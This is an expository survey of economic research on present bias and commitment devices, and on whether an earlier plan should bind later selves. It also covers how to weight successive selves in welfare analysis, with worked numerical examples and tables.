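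Wang (2025), in *An Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, attributes discounting partly to limited attention. In this model, people divide a fixed amount of attention among the rewards in a sequence and give more to larger rewards. This would explain why people who are indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks become less likely to choose the £100 if the experimenter describes it as "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks". Ordinary discounting cannot explain this effect, because adding zero to a discounted sum does not change it. In Wang's model, people give some attention to the £0, which leaves less for the £100 and so reduces its weight.

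In *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, Noor and Takeoka (2026) assume that imagining the future vividly takes mental effort and that people have a limited amount of it. Their agent might prefer $300 in two periods to $100 now, but switch to the $100 if it will also receive $200 next period in either case. Imagining the $200 uses some of the effort that would otherwise go into imagining the $300. The weight the agent gives to the date two periods away therefore depends on what else it has to think about.

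### Who takes up commitment?

People who foresee their own reversals have a reason to restrict their later choices, so demand for commitment can help distinguish these explanations. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer customers a savings account that locked their money until a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but more than a quarter of the customers offered it opened one, and women who gave present-biased answers to hypothetical questions were more likely to do so. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in a comparison group.

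Take-up was lower in another Philippine experiment, in which Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) let smokers deposit money they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Halevy gives the figure as 11 per cent, but the offer still raised the share of smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points. Halevy also cites a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan in which 35 per cent of workers took up pay schemes that served as commitments.

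In week 4 of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let subjects commit themselves by raising the probability that their advance decisions would count from 10 to 90 per cent. When this was free, 47 of the 80 subjects chose to do it. Two weeks earlier, on the first day work was due, these 47 had reduced that day's work by an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the others. This is evidence that poor foresight isn't the whole explanation, because the agent Gabaix and Laibson describe would see no benefit in commitment.

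However, 91 per cent of the subjects preferred flexibility when commitment cost them 25 cents. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, finds the same reluctance to pay in most of the literature, except in Schilbach's 2017 study of drinking among low-income workers in India. Laibson also notes that outside experiments people buy few commitment devices, such as software that blocks websites or alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Yet many people study at universities and work for firms that impose deadlines, attendance rules and progress reports. Universities don't advertise these rules, and Laibson finds that most students don't welcome them. Laibson calls this the commitment puzzle.

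Part of the answer may be that a moderate bias does little harm in many decisions. In a simple model that Laibson uses, effort of e brings an immediate disutility of e²/2 and a benefit of e one period later. With δ = 1, the agent chooses e = β on the day, though in advance it wanted e = 1. Judged in advance, the net values of these efforts are proportional to β − β²/2 and 1/2. The loss is therefore proportional to (1 − β)²/2, which is a fraction (1 − β)² of the best possible result. This is about 1 per cent for β = 0.89 and 6 per cent for β = 0.75, so even someone who predicts their own behaviour perfectly should not pay much to prevent it. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, the average change of plan moved about two minutes of work from one week to the next, and few people would pay 25 cents to stop that.

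Laibson's own solution is that naive people end up with commitment without looking for it. They choose an employer by looking at how well its current workers are doing rather than by predicting how they themselves would respond to its rules. Firms that use deadlines get more work out of present-biased employees and can pay them more, so they attract applicants who don't want deadlines. If this is right, people's acceptance of strict workplaces is weak evidence that they want to be held to their plans.

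### Reading a yes and reading a no

Some people take up commitment by mistake or without caring either way. If all 80 subjects who could commit for free had decided by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 33 would have come up about one time in seven. The committers had shown larger reversals, so not all of them chose at random, but some may have. In a 2021 experiment, Carrera and colleagues offered gym members contracts that rewarded them only if they went often enough, and others that rewarded them only if they went less. About half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less, though it is hard to see how both could serve the same person's plan.

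People may also accept a commitment because of social pressure. A customer might agree to a locked account to please the bank employee who explains it, or to have an excuse when relatives ask for a loan. In the second case the commitment is useful, but it protects the customer from the relatives rather than from a later self.

Someone who sincerely wants commitment can still choose a bad contract. Suppose that by resisting a cigarette, a smoker gives up 10 units of comfort now and gains 15 units of health later. The smoker's β is 0.5, but they believe it is 0.6. They expect to value the health at 9 when the moment comes, so they think an immediate fine of 2 for smoking will be enough to stop them. When the moment comes, they value it at only 7.5. Avoiding the fine raises the value of resisting to 9.5, which is still less than the 10 units of comfort they would give up. They smoke and pay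 the fine, which leaves them worse off than if they had never signed the contract.

Refusals are just as ambiguous. People may refuse commitment out of naivety, but a sophisticated person may also refuse because they might have a good reason to change their plan later. Take someone with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99 who could commit today to wait for $110 on day 31 instead of taking $100 on day 30. Leaving aside the discounting that applies to both payments, commitment leaves them better off by 108.9 − 100 = 8.9. But if an emergency on day 30 makes cash on that day worth twice as much, commitment leaves them worse off by 200 − 108.9 = 91.1. A 9 per cent chance of such an emergency is enough to make them refuse, even if they are certain that without commitment they will take the $100.

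### Which choice do people stand by?

People usually choose commitment in advance, when they still hold the preferences that favour the plan, so take-up is weaker evidence that they side with their earlier plans than it is sometimes taken to be. The subjects who voted in week 4 to make their advance decisions count did so a week before the work was due. Their votes show that some people foresee a conflict and want their current plan to prevail, but not whether they would still want that when they had to do the work.

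It would be better to ask people directly whether they regard one of their choices as a mistake. Frederick and colleagues remark that people do not regard their departures from the discounted-utility model as errors, and that these departures need not break any rule that people think they should follow. They differ in this respect from many of the better-known departures from expected-utility theory. But the remark covers many patterns besides reversals, and someone who sees nothing wrong with valuing two delays differently may still regret abandoning a plan.

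Another approach is to see what people choose when they understand the consequences better. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which early retirement fell by four percentage points after older workers learned about the benefits of claiming their Social Security pensions later. They argue that such choices are closer to what people really want, because impatience caused by poor foresight would disappear if people saw the consequences clearly. The argument is convincing for people who were misinformed, but not for someone who knows exactly how good the cake will taste and how they will feel about it tomorrow.

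In the experiments that asked people twice, neither Halevy nor Augenblick and colleagues showed people their earlier answers when they chose again. Halevy withheld them because students might repeat an answer just to look consistent. So a student who wanted $103 to wait a week when asked in advance, but $106 when asked on the day, never had to say which answer was a mistake, or whether either was.

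## Should the first plan be binding?

When a person's earlier and later choices conflict, behavioural economists usually side with the earlier one. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) observes that they tend to judge a policy by how well it serves the first self's preferences, and that their critics call this arbitrary.

### Trades that end in a sure loss

One traditional argument for consistency is that an inconsistent agent will pay to undo its own decisions. Economists and philosophers use the terms "money pump" and "Dutch book" for a series of trades that guarantees someone a loss. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) gives the example of an agent that lives for three days. Its utility is the logarithm of its consumption, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. It is naive, so on day 1 it expects that on day 2 it will care equally about days 2 and 3.

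| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent starts with | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After a trade on day 1 | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| After a trade on day 2 | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

On day 1 the agent wants equal amounts on days 2 and 3, and it gives up a little of its total to get them. On day 2 it wants twice as much that day as on day 3, so it gives up a little more to move consumption back to day 2. The agent is indifferent to each trade at the time, so the trader needs to add only a tiny amount to make it accept. After both trades, the agent has less on every day than it started with.

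A sophisticated agent would refuse the first offer, because it knows it would trade back to a two-to-one ratio on day 2. Laibson shows that the cheapest package it would accept is the 3, 2 and 1 it already has. Competition between traders protects even the naive agent, which then gets 3, 1.5 and 1.5 on day 1 and returns to 3, 2 and 1 on day 2. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that no consumer in a competitive market makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, whatever they believe about their future behaviour. Their theorem assumes that utility is separable across dates, and *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* warns that consumers with changing tastes are in general vulnerable. An earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) found that, with transaction costs, sure losses are plausible only if people misjudge what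 they will do.

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money to a money pump even if they foresee all the offers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). But a present-biased agent does not have circular preferences at any one time, so the threat of exploitation gives it a reason to predict its own behaviour, not to obey its first plan. Callender (2018), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, builds the best case for exponential discounting from a dominance argument and the assumption that preferences should not be arbitrary, but rejects it.

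However, trading can leave an agent worse off even if nobody exploits it. Suppose the agent in Laibson's example is sophisticated and starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5. In a competitive market it ends up with 3, 2 and 1, which all three of its selves consider worse than the starting amounts. The first self values the starting amounts at 1.47 and the final ones at 1.45, but it trades because it cannot make the second self keep them. If the first self did nothing, the second would swap its 2 and 1.5 for 2.33 and 1.17, an outcome the first self values at only 1.42.

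### Keeping a plan after preferences shift

The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks that a rational agent can stick to its plan without a contract, even if it later prefers something else. He calls such an agent resolute. David Gauthier reaches a similar view by asking which way of deliberating best serves an agent's concerns. The best way of deliberating need not be the one that picks the best action on every occasion.

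McClennen and Gauthier both apply this to a puzzle that Gregory Kavka invented in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will arrive in the morning, so by the afternoon you'll have no reason to drink. If you foresee this tonight, you cannot form the intention, and you get nothing. A resolute person can form it, because they will drink the toxin. Both philosophers conclude that drinking it is rational.

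Many people find this conclusion absurd. It also supports the first plan less than it may seem to. In the toxin puzzle, the person who has to drink the toxin is already a million dollars richer for having planned to drink it. But someone who planned to wait for $110 has gained nothing from the plan by day 30, when they would rather have the $100. Gauthier's reasoning could still apply if the choice came up every month, as it does for someone with a personal rule.

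Michael Bratman's account relies less on past benefits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman holds that we can achieve complicated goals only if we take our plans seriously, so there is some rational pressure to stick to a plan unless something is wrong with it. A planner should also consider how they will see the choice when the plan ends. Someone who takes the $100 on day 30 will regret it on day 31, while someone who waits will be glad they did. Bratman doesn't think regret always settles the question, and in later work he suggests that a planner may be under pressure to change their present preferences instead of acting against them.

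Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are needed in many cases of temptation. Someone browsing the web instead of writing an important memo has to stop in time to finish the memo, but doesn't have to stop at a moment chosen beforehand. Others deny that a past plan has any authority of its own. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* discusses a view known as time-slice rationality, on which every basic requirement of rationality concerns a single time. On this view, a past plan matters only as far as the person's current beliefs and desires give it weight.

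Regret can also favour a different plan from the first one. In a model of lifetime saving, Caliendo and Findley find that a hyperbolic discounter at any later age wants to save less from then on than the first self planned, but wishes they had saved more than planned up to then. If regret were the test, the first plan would save too little.

### A plan that every self prefers

The first self's plan would need no special authority if all the other selves preferred it to what would happen without it. Caliendo and Findley show that they often do. For example, a tree might bear one piece of fruit at each step. The current self can eat it unripe, for 1 unit of utility, or leave it until the next step, when it will be worth 2. With β = 0.4 and δ = 1, the current self values those 2 units at only 0.8, so every self eats its fruit unripe, although it would like all its successors to wait.

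Now suppose a rule makes every self wait. The self that gives up the first piece loses 0.2 on it but gains 0.4 on each later piece, so it favours the rule if there is at least one later piece. With β = 0.1, it would lose 0.8 and gain only 0.1 on each later piece, so it would favour the rule only if there were at least nine. The selves after it favour the rule more readily because they inherit ripe fruit. Caliendo and Findley explain that when there are many selves, each has little control over the outcome, so the equilibrium is far from what any of them wants. If only two selves make choices, the plan never benefits both.

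The savings example with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 gives the same result. The first self consumes 7.0 per cent of its wealth and wants each later self to consume 5 per cent, but in equilibrium every later self also consumes 7.0 per cent. The table shows how the second self values three possibilities if it starts with one unit of wealth that earns no return. The values are negative because they are sums of logarithms of small fractions, and values closer to zero are better.

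| Consumption from the second year on | Second self's valuation |
|---|---|
| 7.0 per cent this year, 5 per cent afterwards (its own ideal) | −56.43 |
| 5 per cent every year (the first self's plan) | −56.48 |
| 7.0 per cent every year (equilibrium) | −57.33 |

The second self would rather be exempt from the plan, but the exemption is worth only about 0.4 per cent of its wealth. Having the plan instead of the equilibrium is worth about 6 per cent of its wealth, and even more to later selves.

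This calculation assumes that no self cares about past consumption. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel object that there is no evidence for that assumption, and that a self that values the memory of earlier spending has some reason to approve of its predecessors' overspending. Caliendo and Findley therefore vary the weight on the past in a model of someone eating a cake over several days. With β = 0.7 and δ = 1, if the selves ignore the past, the first self's plan is better for every self when the cake lasts at least four days. If they value past consumption as highly as present consumption, the cake must last at least eight days.

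In the savings example, though, every self would also prefer a plan to consume 4 or 6 per cent a year over the equilibrium. Their agreement is therefore a reason for some restraint, but not specifically for the 5 per cent that the first self wants.

With few steps, the first self's plan may itself fail this test. In *Liberal parentalism*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2020) describe a child who has three days to finish a chore of size 3. Doing an amount x in one day takes x² hours, so spreading the work evenly takes the least time. The child has β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and gives full weight to hours already worked. The last three columns show the hours of work as each day's self weighs them, so lower is better.

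| | Amounts done on days 1, 2 and 3 | First self | Second self | Third self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.65, 0.78, 1.57 | 1.96 | 2.26 | 3.49 |
| First self's plan | 0.60, 1.20, 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.52 | 3.24 |
| A compromise | 0.74, 0.78, 1.48 | 1.94 | 2.25 | 3.34 |

The first self's plan leaves the second self worse off than the equilibrium does, because it shifts work onto day 2. The compromise helps all three selves by making the first self do more. Heifetz and colleagues prove that if the agent is sophisticated, such a compromise exists for almost all preferences.

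If the child is naive, there may be no such plan. The first self expects to do 0.60, 1.20 and 1.20 anyway, so it sees any other plan as a loss, but the plan it expects is bad for the second self. Heifetz and colleagues suggest that a parent could then minimise the largest disappointment. Here the parent would choose amounts of about 0.67, 0.98 and 1.35, which leave each of the first two selves 0.04 weighted hours worse off and the third 0.33 better off.

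### Why the first date?

Anyone who defends the first plan when the selves disagree has to explain what is special about its date. In the savings example, the first self wants to consume 5 per cent in the second year. A plan made a year later would raise this to 7.0 per cent and postpone the restraint until the third year. The same person, with the same β and δ, makes both plans, and they differ only because they are made at different times.

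Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer complain that this kind of welfare analysis has the planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". The later selves have to live with a plan they had no say in. Bernheim and Rangel would instead count every self and call one outcome better than another only if it is better under a wide range of assumptions about how people value their past.

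Defenders of the first plan often reply that people judge better from a distance. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, finds this plausible when someone decides a year in advance whether to take up smoking. But an early commitment can also serve an immediate desire. Rasmusen imagines a person who makes a binding commitment to climb Mount Everest without oxygen next year so that they can boast about it at a party tonight. The climber's later selves bear all the danger, and the self that made the plan is no more level-headed than they are.

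Organisations face the same problem when their staff change. In *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, Webb (2026) notes that many public institutions commit to a fixed schedule of discount rates, and asks what principle could justify this when later decision makers have different tastes.

### Paying the later selves

A planner who cannot overrule the later selves might compensate them. *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla, 2004) develops this idea for smokers. A cigarette tax can help a present-biased 20-year-old who wants to smoke less in future. But the benefit of commitment shrinks with age. A self near the end of life has almost no future behaviour left to control, so the tax mostly makes its cigarettes more expensive.

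Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla propose that smokers could buy a licence early in life. In their three-period model it works as follows:

1. In the first period, the smoker pays a fee for the licence.
2. In the second, they pay a tax on each packet and receive a fixed sum equal to the tax they are expected to pay.
3. In the third, they receive a small bonus.

For example, someone expected to smoke 200 packets at a tax of $1 each would receive $200. They could afford the same cigarettes as before, but each packet they gave up would save them an extra dollar, so they would smoke less and save more. If the tax is small, the second self is almost as well off as without it, and the bonus makes up the difference. The first self pays for the arrangement through the fee and gains because the second self smokes less.

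The second self might pocket the $200 and evade the tax, but the government could fine it the unpaid amount later. Naive smokers are harder to deal with because they won't buy the licence. Compulsory taxes would reach them, but Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla consider such taxes paternalistic, since imposing them means deciding that the smokers' own preferences are misinformed.

Compensation is harder when the early self bears the loss. Rasmusen gives the example of a vice that is worth $5,000 to a person now but that their later self would pay $20,000 to prevent. The later self would gain enough from a ban to compensate the earlier self, but the money would have to come from the person's future income, which they may be unable to borrow against. Without the payment, the ban benefits the later self at the earlier self's expense.

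Compensation may be necessary even if a planner makes better decisions than individuals do, because early selves can gain from planning while later ones lose. *Welfare Implications of Non-unitary Time Discounting* (Ohdoi and Futagami, 2019) studies people who discount consumption and leisure at different constant rates, which makes them inconsistent in the same way as the agent in the Procrastinator's Peril. If people discount leisure more steeply, all their selves are better off under a planner than in a free market. If they discount consumption more steeply, only the selves before a certain date are better off under the planner, and all later ones prefer the market. With the same capital, any self would do better under the planner, so the later selves must prefer the market because they inherit more capital there. The paper's planner cannot commit to a plan and decides afresh in each period,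 so the result doesn't directly test the first self's plan.

### Judging welfare by β = 1

Many economists judge people's welfare as if they had no present bias, so they don't have to choose which date's preferences to use. They keep a person's δ but set β to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe this as the point of view of a fictitious self that exists before the first period and makes no decisions. In the savings example, the recommended plan is to consume 5 per cent of wealth every year. Because only exponential discounting remains, the advice is the same at every date.

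The recommendation differs from the first self's plan only in the first year, when that self wants to consume 7.0 per cent. Caliendo and Findley say that the two are almost indistinguishable over many periods with realistic values of β. They can differ considerably in a model with only three periods, or if β is very low.

The case for setting β to 1 is strongest if present bias is a kind of error. Rasmusen quotes Bernheim and Rangel's example of American visitors to London, who often look left before stepping into the road although they know that traffic comes from the right. Nobody would infer that they want to be hit by a truck, and they would be grateful to anyone who pulled them back. If a smoker reaches for a cigarette just as automatically, the choice is poor evidence of what the smoker wants.

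But some people may simply care more about the present, and then the β = 1 criterion overrides every one of their selves. Each self in the savings example would choose 7.0 per cent for its own year, and none would choose 5. Caliendo and Findley prefer the first self's plan partly because somebody actually held it, whereas the β = 1 criterion "was never the goal of any of the selves".

The β = 1 rule leaves all the savers better off than the equilibrium does, so they have some reason to accept it. A self with a single piece of unripe fruit and no more to come has no such reason, because with β = 0.4 it would eat the fruit now, and the rule makes it wait for its successor's benefit. To justify the rule in this case, an economist has to treat the β of 0.4 as a defect in the person's judgement while accepting their δ as a matter of taste. Ramsey thought it indefensible to discount later enjoyments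 at all, so he would have corrected δ as well.

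## What does an agent maximise if it adds up the value at every step?

Instead of following one date's valuation, an agent could count all its selves by maximising a weighted sum of their values:

W = ω_0V_0 + ω_1V_1 + ω_2V_2 + …

The number ω_t is the weight the agent gives to V_t. Each V_t is itself a weighted sum of utilities, so we can collect the terms and see how much each step counts in total. The self at step s and all the selves before it include u_s in their values, so W gives u_s the weight

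q_s = ω_0D(s) + ω_1D(s − 1) + … + ω_sD(0).

### Why later steps count more

Suppose the selves discount exponentially with δ = 0.9 and the agent weights them equally. Only the first self counts u_0, so u_0 gets a weight of 1. The first self counts u_1 at 0.9 and the second counts it in full, so its total weight is 1.9. For u_2 the total is 0.81 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.71, and the weights keep rising towards 10. Each self prefers its utility sooner, but the sum gives later utility more weight because more selves count it.

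An agent that adds up the value at every step stays consistent only if it keeps counting its past selves. Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, expect a planner acting for a person to be tempted to redo the sum without the past selves, since nothing can now change how they felt.

Redoing the sum can lead to endless delay. Suppose the agent can take a prize once, and the prize shrinks by 40 per cent with each step of waiting. Any single self would take it immediately, because waiting one step leaves only 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of its value. The agent that adds up its selves' values compares:

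| When the agent takes the prize | Size of the prize | Weight of the step | Contribution to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one step | 0.60 | 1.90 | 1.14 |
| After two steps | 0.36 | 2.71 | 0.98 |

The agent plans to wait exactly one step and then take the prize. At the next step, it drops V_0 and restarts with weights of 1, 1.9 and 2.71. The remaining prizes are in the same proportions as before, so it waits again, and it never takes the prize. If it had kept V_0 in the sum, it would still have compared 1.14 with 0.98 and taken the prize as planned.

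Giving later selves less weight doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the agent multiplies the weight by 0.9 for each later self, the utilities at the first three steps get weights of 1, 1.8 and 2.43. The second step counts 1.8 times as much as the first, but the third counts 1.35 times as much as the second, so the agent will still change its mind about some choices.

### Weights that keep the agent consistent

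By Strotz's theorem, an agent that restarts its sum at every step stays consistent only if the ratio between successive weights on the utilities is constant. If we call this ratio γ, then q_s = γ^s. The agent then behaves like an exponential discounter with factor γ, and we can work out which weights on the selves produce this behaviour.

From one step to the next, all the earlier selves multiply utility by another δ, and one new self joins the sum. Therefore q_s = δq_{s−1} + ω_s. Putting in the powers of γ gives

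ω_0 = 1 and ω_s = γ^s − δγ^{s−1} = γ^{s−1}(γ − δ) for s ≥ 1.

Caplin and Leahy give the same formula. With δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95, the weights on the selves are 1, 0.05, 0.0475, 0.0451 and so on. The weight on u_2 is then 0.81 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.0475 = 0.9025, which is 0.95².

We can also see why the agent can now forget its past selves. The first self's value is V_0 = u_0 + 0.9V_1, so

W = u_0 + 0.95V_1 + 0.0475V_2 + … = u_0 + 0.95(V_1 + 0.05V_2 + …).

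The expression in brackets is the same sum started one step later, so an agent that drops V_0 and restarts ranks its remaining options as it did before.

The weights on later selves are positive only if γ is greater than δ. If γ = δ, they are zero and the first self decides everything. If γ were 0.85, the second self's weight would be −0.05, so the second self's liking for an option would count against it. An agent that is consistent in this way and gives every self a positive weight must therefore be more patient than any of those selves.

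The weight given to the later selves depends on γ. If γ is below 1, the first self's share of the total weight is (1 − γ)/(1 − δ).

| γ, when δ = 0.9 | Weight of the second self | First self's share of all weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% |

### Present-biased selves

If the selves are quasi-hyperbolic, the agent can give the self at step t the weight [δ(1 − β)]^t. W is then exactly the sum of utilities discounted at the selves' own δ, and does not depend on β.

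To see why, we can take a later utility u_s and leave out the factor δ^s, which all the contributions share. The first self contributes β. The second has a weight of 1 − β, so it contributes β(1 − β), and the third contributes β(1 − β)². Each of these selves contributes a fraction β of the amount still needed to reach 1. The self at step s does not apply β to its own utility, so it contributes all of the remainder.

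In the opening example, where β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99, each self has 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 times the weight of the one before. On day 30 the person values $100 now at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 87.1. Tomorrow's self values the $110 at 110 and attaches no value to money received the day before. Adding that self's weighted value, 0.198 × 110 = 21.8, raises the value of waiting to 108.9, which is more than 100, so the person waits.

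The β = 1 criterion is a weighted sum of the selves' objectives, although no self ever aimed at it. So if every self prefers one option to another, that option also scores higher under the β = 1 criterion. In the savings example, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the first self still has 72 per cent of the total weight.

Drugeon and Wigniolle (2017), in *On Time-Consistent Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, find all the weights that work. A sum of the values of quasi-hyperbolic selves is consistent if and only if, for some γ of at least δ and below 1,

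ω_t = [(γ − δ)γ^t + βδ(δ(1 − β))^t] / (γ − δ(1 − β)),

up to a common multiple. With γ = δ this becomes [δ(1 − β)]^t, and with β = 1 it becomes the formula for exponential selves.

Drugeon and Wigniolle compare this with a planner who counts only the selves of the current period, and so must play a game against its own successors. In one of their models, people have logarithmic utility and each year's output depends on the capital invested the year before. If output is proportional to the cube root of that capital, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the successive planners invest 24 per cent of output each year, while a planner who maximises the consistent sum with γ = δ invests 32 per cent.

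These results assume that selves do not care about the past. If every self valued past money as much as present money, the weights in the $100 example would favour taking the $100, by 124.7 to 114.3. The sum therefore supports the β = 1 criterion only if people care much less about the past than about the present.

### Regret without broken plans

Caplin and Leahy think people care less about the past. Most people would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than have to do it this evening, and would rather have a good meal tonight than have had one ten years ago. Forgetting is a reason to discount the past, much as the chance of dying is a reason to discount the future.

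An exponential discounter can keep to a plan and still regret it. The agent's selves at different times would agree about the past as well as the future only if each valued past utility more the further back it lay. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 a year, a thirty-year-old would have to care 17 times as much about an apple eaten at age three as about one eaten today. Someone who cares less than this about the past will wish that their earlier selves had spent less and saved more.

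Caplin and Leahy use this to criticise the usual practice of judging policies by the preferences people reveal when they choose. Suppose each self multiplies value by 0.9 for every step it lies away, in the past or the future. For any two neighbouring steps, the selves up to the earlier step give the later one 0.9 times as much weight as the earlier one, and the selves from the later step onwards give it 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much. In a weighted sum of all the selves' values, the later step's relative weight lies between these two ratios, and it is 0.9 only if the sum gives no weight to any self after the earlier step.

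A plan is Pareto optimal if no change would help one self without harming another. The plan people choose for themselves is Pareto optimal, but it is the most short-sighted such plan. Caplin and Leahy call judging by this plan the "dictatorship of the present".

The effect could be large. Caliendo and Findley (2016), in *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, model someone who earns from age 25, retires at 65 and dies at 80, and who discounts both the future and the past at 2 per cent a year. The person never departs from the original plan, but at 65 they wish they had saved about three times as much. Maximising a sum that weights all the selves equally would mean saving about twice as much as they did.

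But a 65-year-old's regret at not having saved more is no more impartial than a 25-year-old's temptation to spend. The 65-year-old would not have to give up anything for the extra savings, just as the 25-year-old will not have to live on what is left. Their disagreement shows that the younger self's view is biased, but not that the older self's view is better.

The later self also cannot compensate the earlier one. Suppose δ = 0.9 and an investment turns 1 unit of utility now into 1.08 at the next step. The current self values the return at 0.97, so it loses by investing. In the sum, with γ = 0.95, the return is worth 1.03, so an agent that maximises the sum invests. Caplin and Leahy (2023), in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, point out that generations overlap, so a government can often help the young more cheaply by taxing the old. Selves never overlap,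 so saving and investing are the only ways to help later ones. Caplin and Leahy acknowledge that such investments benefit later selves but leave the current self worse off.

### Several people with different discount factors

An agent that serves several people has more values to add up. Jackson and Yariv showed that if such an agent counts only the people's current selves, it cannot discount at a constant rate and respect unanimity without making someone a dictator. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, avoid this result by counting later generations too. In their model, each person lives for one period and cares about what comes after, and a descendant with the same tastes and discount function then replaces them. We can equally think of the descendant as the person's next self.

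Feng and Ke's planner discounts at a constant factor γ and gives some weight to every person in every generation. It must follow a unanimous preference only if all present and future people share it. When people discount exponentially and the horizon is finite, they prove that:

- if everyone has the same tastes, such a planner exists if and only if γ is above the lowest individual discount factor
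- if people's tastes differ enough that nobody's utility function is a combination of the others', such a planner exists if and only if γ is above the highest individual discount factor.

For present-biased people, the same thresholds apply to their long-run factors δ and not to β, as long as the horizon is long enough.

Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8, show why tastes matter. A planner with γ = 0.7 would refuse to give up one flower bed now for 1.4 at the next step, because it values the later ones at 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 of a flower bed now.

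If both people love flowers, the planner is allowed to refuse the exchange. Constantine's present self values the later flower beds at only 0.7 and also wants to refuse, so the preference for the exchange isn't unanimous. But if only Patience cares about flowers and Constantine cares only about music, neither of them wants to refuse. Patience's present self values the later flower beds at 1.12, and her next self values them even more. If the exchange also brings Constantine a little extra music, every self of both people wants it. The planner can avoid such mistakes only if it is at least as patient about flowers as Patience, and it has to use the same γ for music.

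To be that patient about music, the planner has to give weight to Constantine's later selves. If γ = 0.85 and the two people's present selves each have a weight of 0.5, Patience's next self gets a weight of 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.8) = 0.025 and Constantine's gets 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.5) = 0.175. The more impatient a person is, the more weight the planner has to give their later selves.

The lower threshold also permits less than it seems to. Suppose the two share their tastes and the planner uses γ = 0.6. The weight that Patience's first self gives to utility s steps ahead is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, while the planner's total is multiplied by 0.6. Her starting share therefore can't exceed 0.75^s without the planner giving someone else a negative weight. With a horizon of 20 steps, her share is at most 0.3 per cent. With no last step, no positive share is small enough, and Feng and Ke show that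 the threshold then rises to the highest discount factor even if everyone has the same tastes.

This limit holds in the long run even if the planner's discount factor is not constant. Feng and Ke (2018) prove in *Supplement to "Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto"* that, with no last period, the planner's long-run discount factor must be at least that of the most patient person.

Feng and Ke see their result as support for the near-zero discount rate in the Stern Review, an influential report on the economics of climate change. If anyone in a varied population hardly discounts, the planner must hardly discount either. But then one very patient person can set the limit for millions of people. The threshold may also depend on details of people's tastes that nobody can measure, because a small difference in tastes is enough to move it from the lowest discount factor to the highest.

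Billot and Qu, in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, object to planners that are more patient than the people they serve, and blame the unanimity condition. In their example, Ana and Bob are deciding whether to have a child. With equal weight on each, the numbers are:

| | Years with a young child | Years with an adult child | Discount factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.96 | −2.00 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
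| Bob | −1.90 | 18.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average utility | 0.03 | 8.00 | | positive for any factor |

Ana and Bob both oppose having the child, Ana because she worries about the later years and Bob because he dislikes the early ones. Billot and Qu would follow a unanimous preference only if it survives when people swap discount factors. With Bob's factor, Ana would want the child, so their agreement doesn't count. With further conditions, this requirement leads to a discount factor that is a weighted average of the individual ones.

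The example is a good reason to distrust agreement among present selves. It is a weaker objection to Feng and Ke, because Bob's later self wants the child, so their condition does not apply either. An average factor also has a drawback. In the flower-bed example it would lie between 0.5 and 0.8, and a planner with a factor of 0.7 would turn down an exchange that both people want at every date.

### Does the sum count the same utility twice?

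With equal weights, W counts u_2 three times, once for each self that cares about it. Ronald Dworkin and others have argued that assessing welfare should exclude people's concern for others, because the others' well-being is already in the total. On this view, the agent should add up the utilities u_s and ignore the V's.

The answer depends on what V_t measures. Caplin and Leahy distinguish two interpretations, tracing one to the economist William Stanley Jevons and the other to the economist Paul Samuelson. On Jevons's view, people care about the future because they enjoy looking forward to it. A holiday then gives pleasure in anticipation, on the day and in memory, so it is right to count it each time. On Samuelson's view, the holiday gives pleasure only once, and V_t is the opinion of a decision maker who weighs up different dates, so the sum combines opinions, much as an election does.

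Neither interpretation fully justifies the weights of 1, 1.9 and 2.71. The first requires δ to measure how much people enjoy anticipation, but someone may save for old age without enjoying the thought of it. Under the second, u_2 gets more weight than u_0 only because the count starts at step 0 and leaves out any earlier selves who had opinions about that step.

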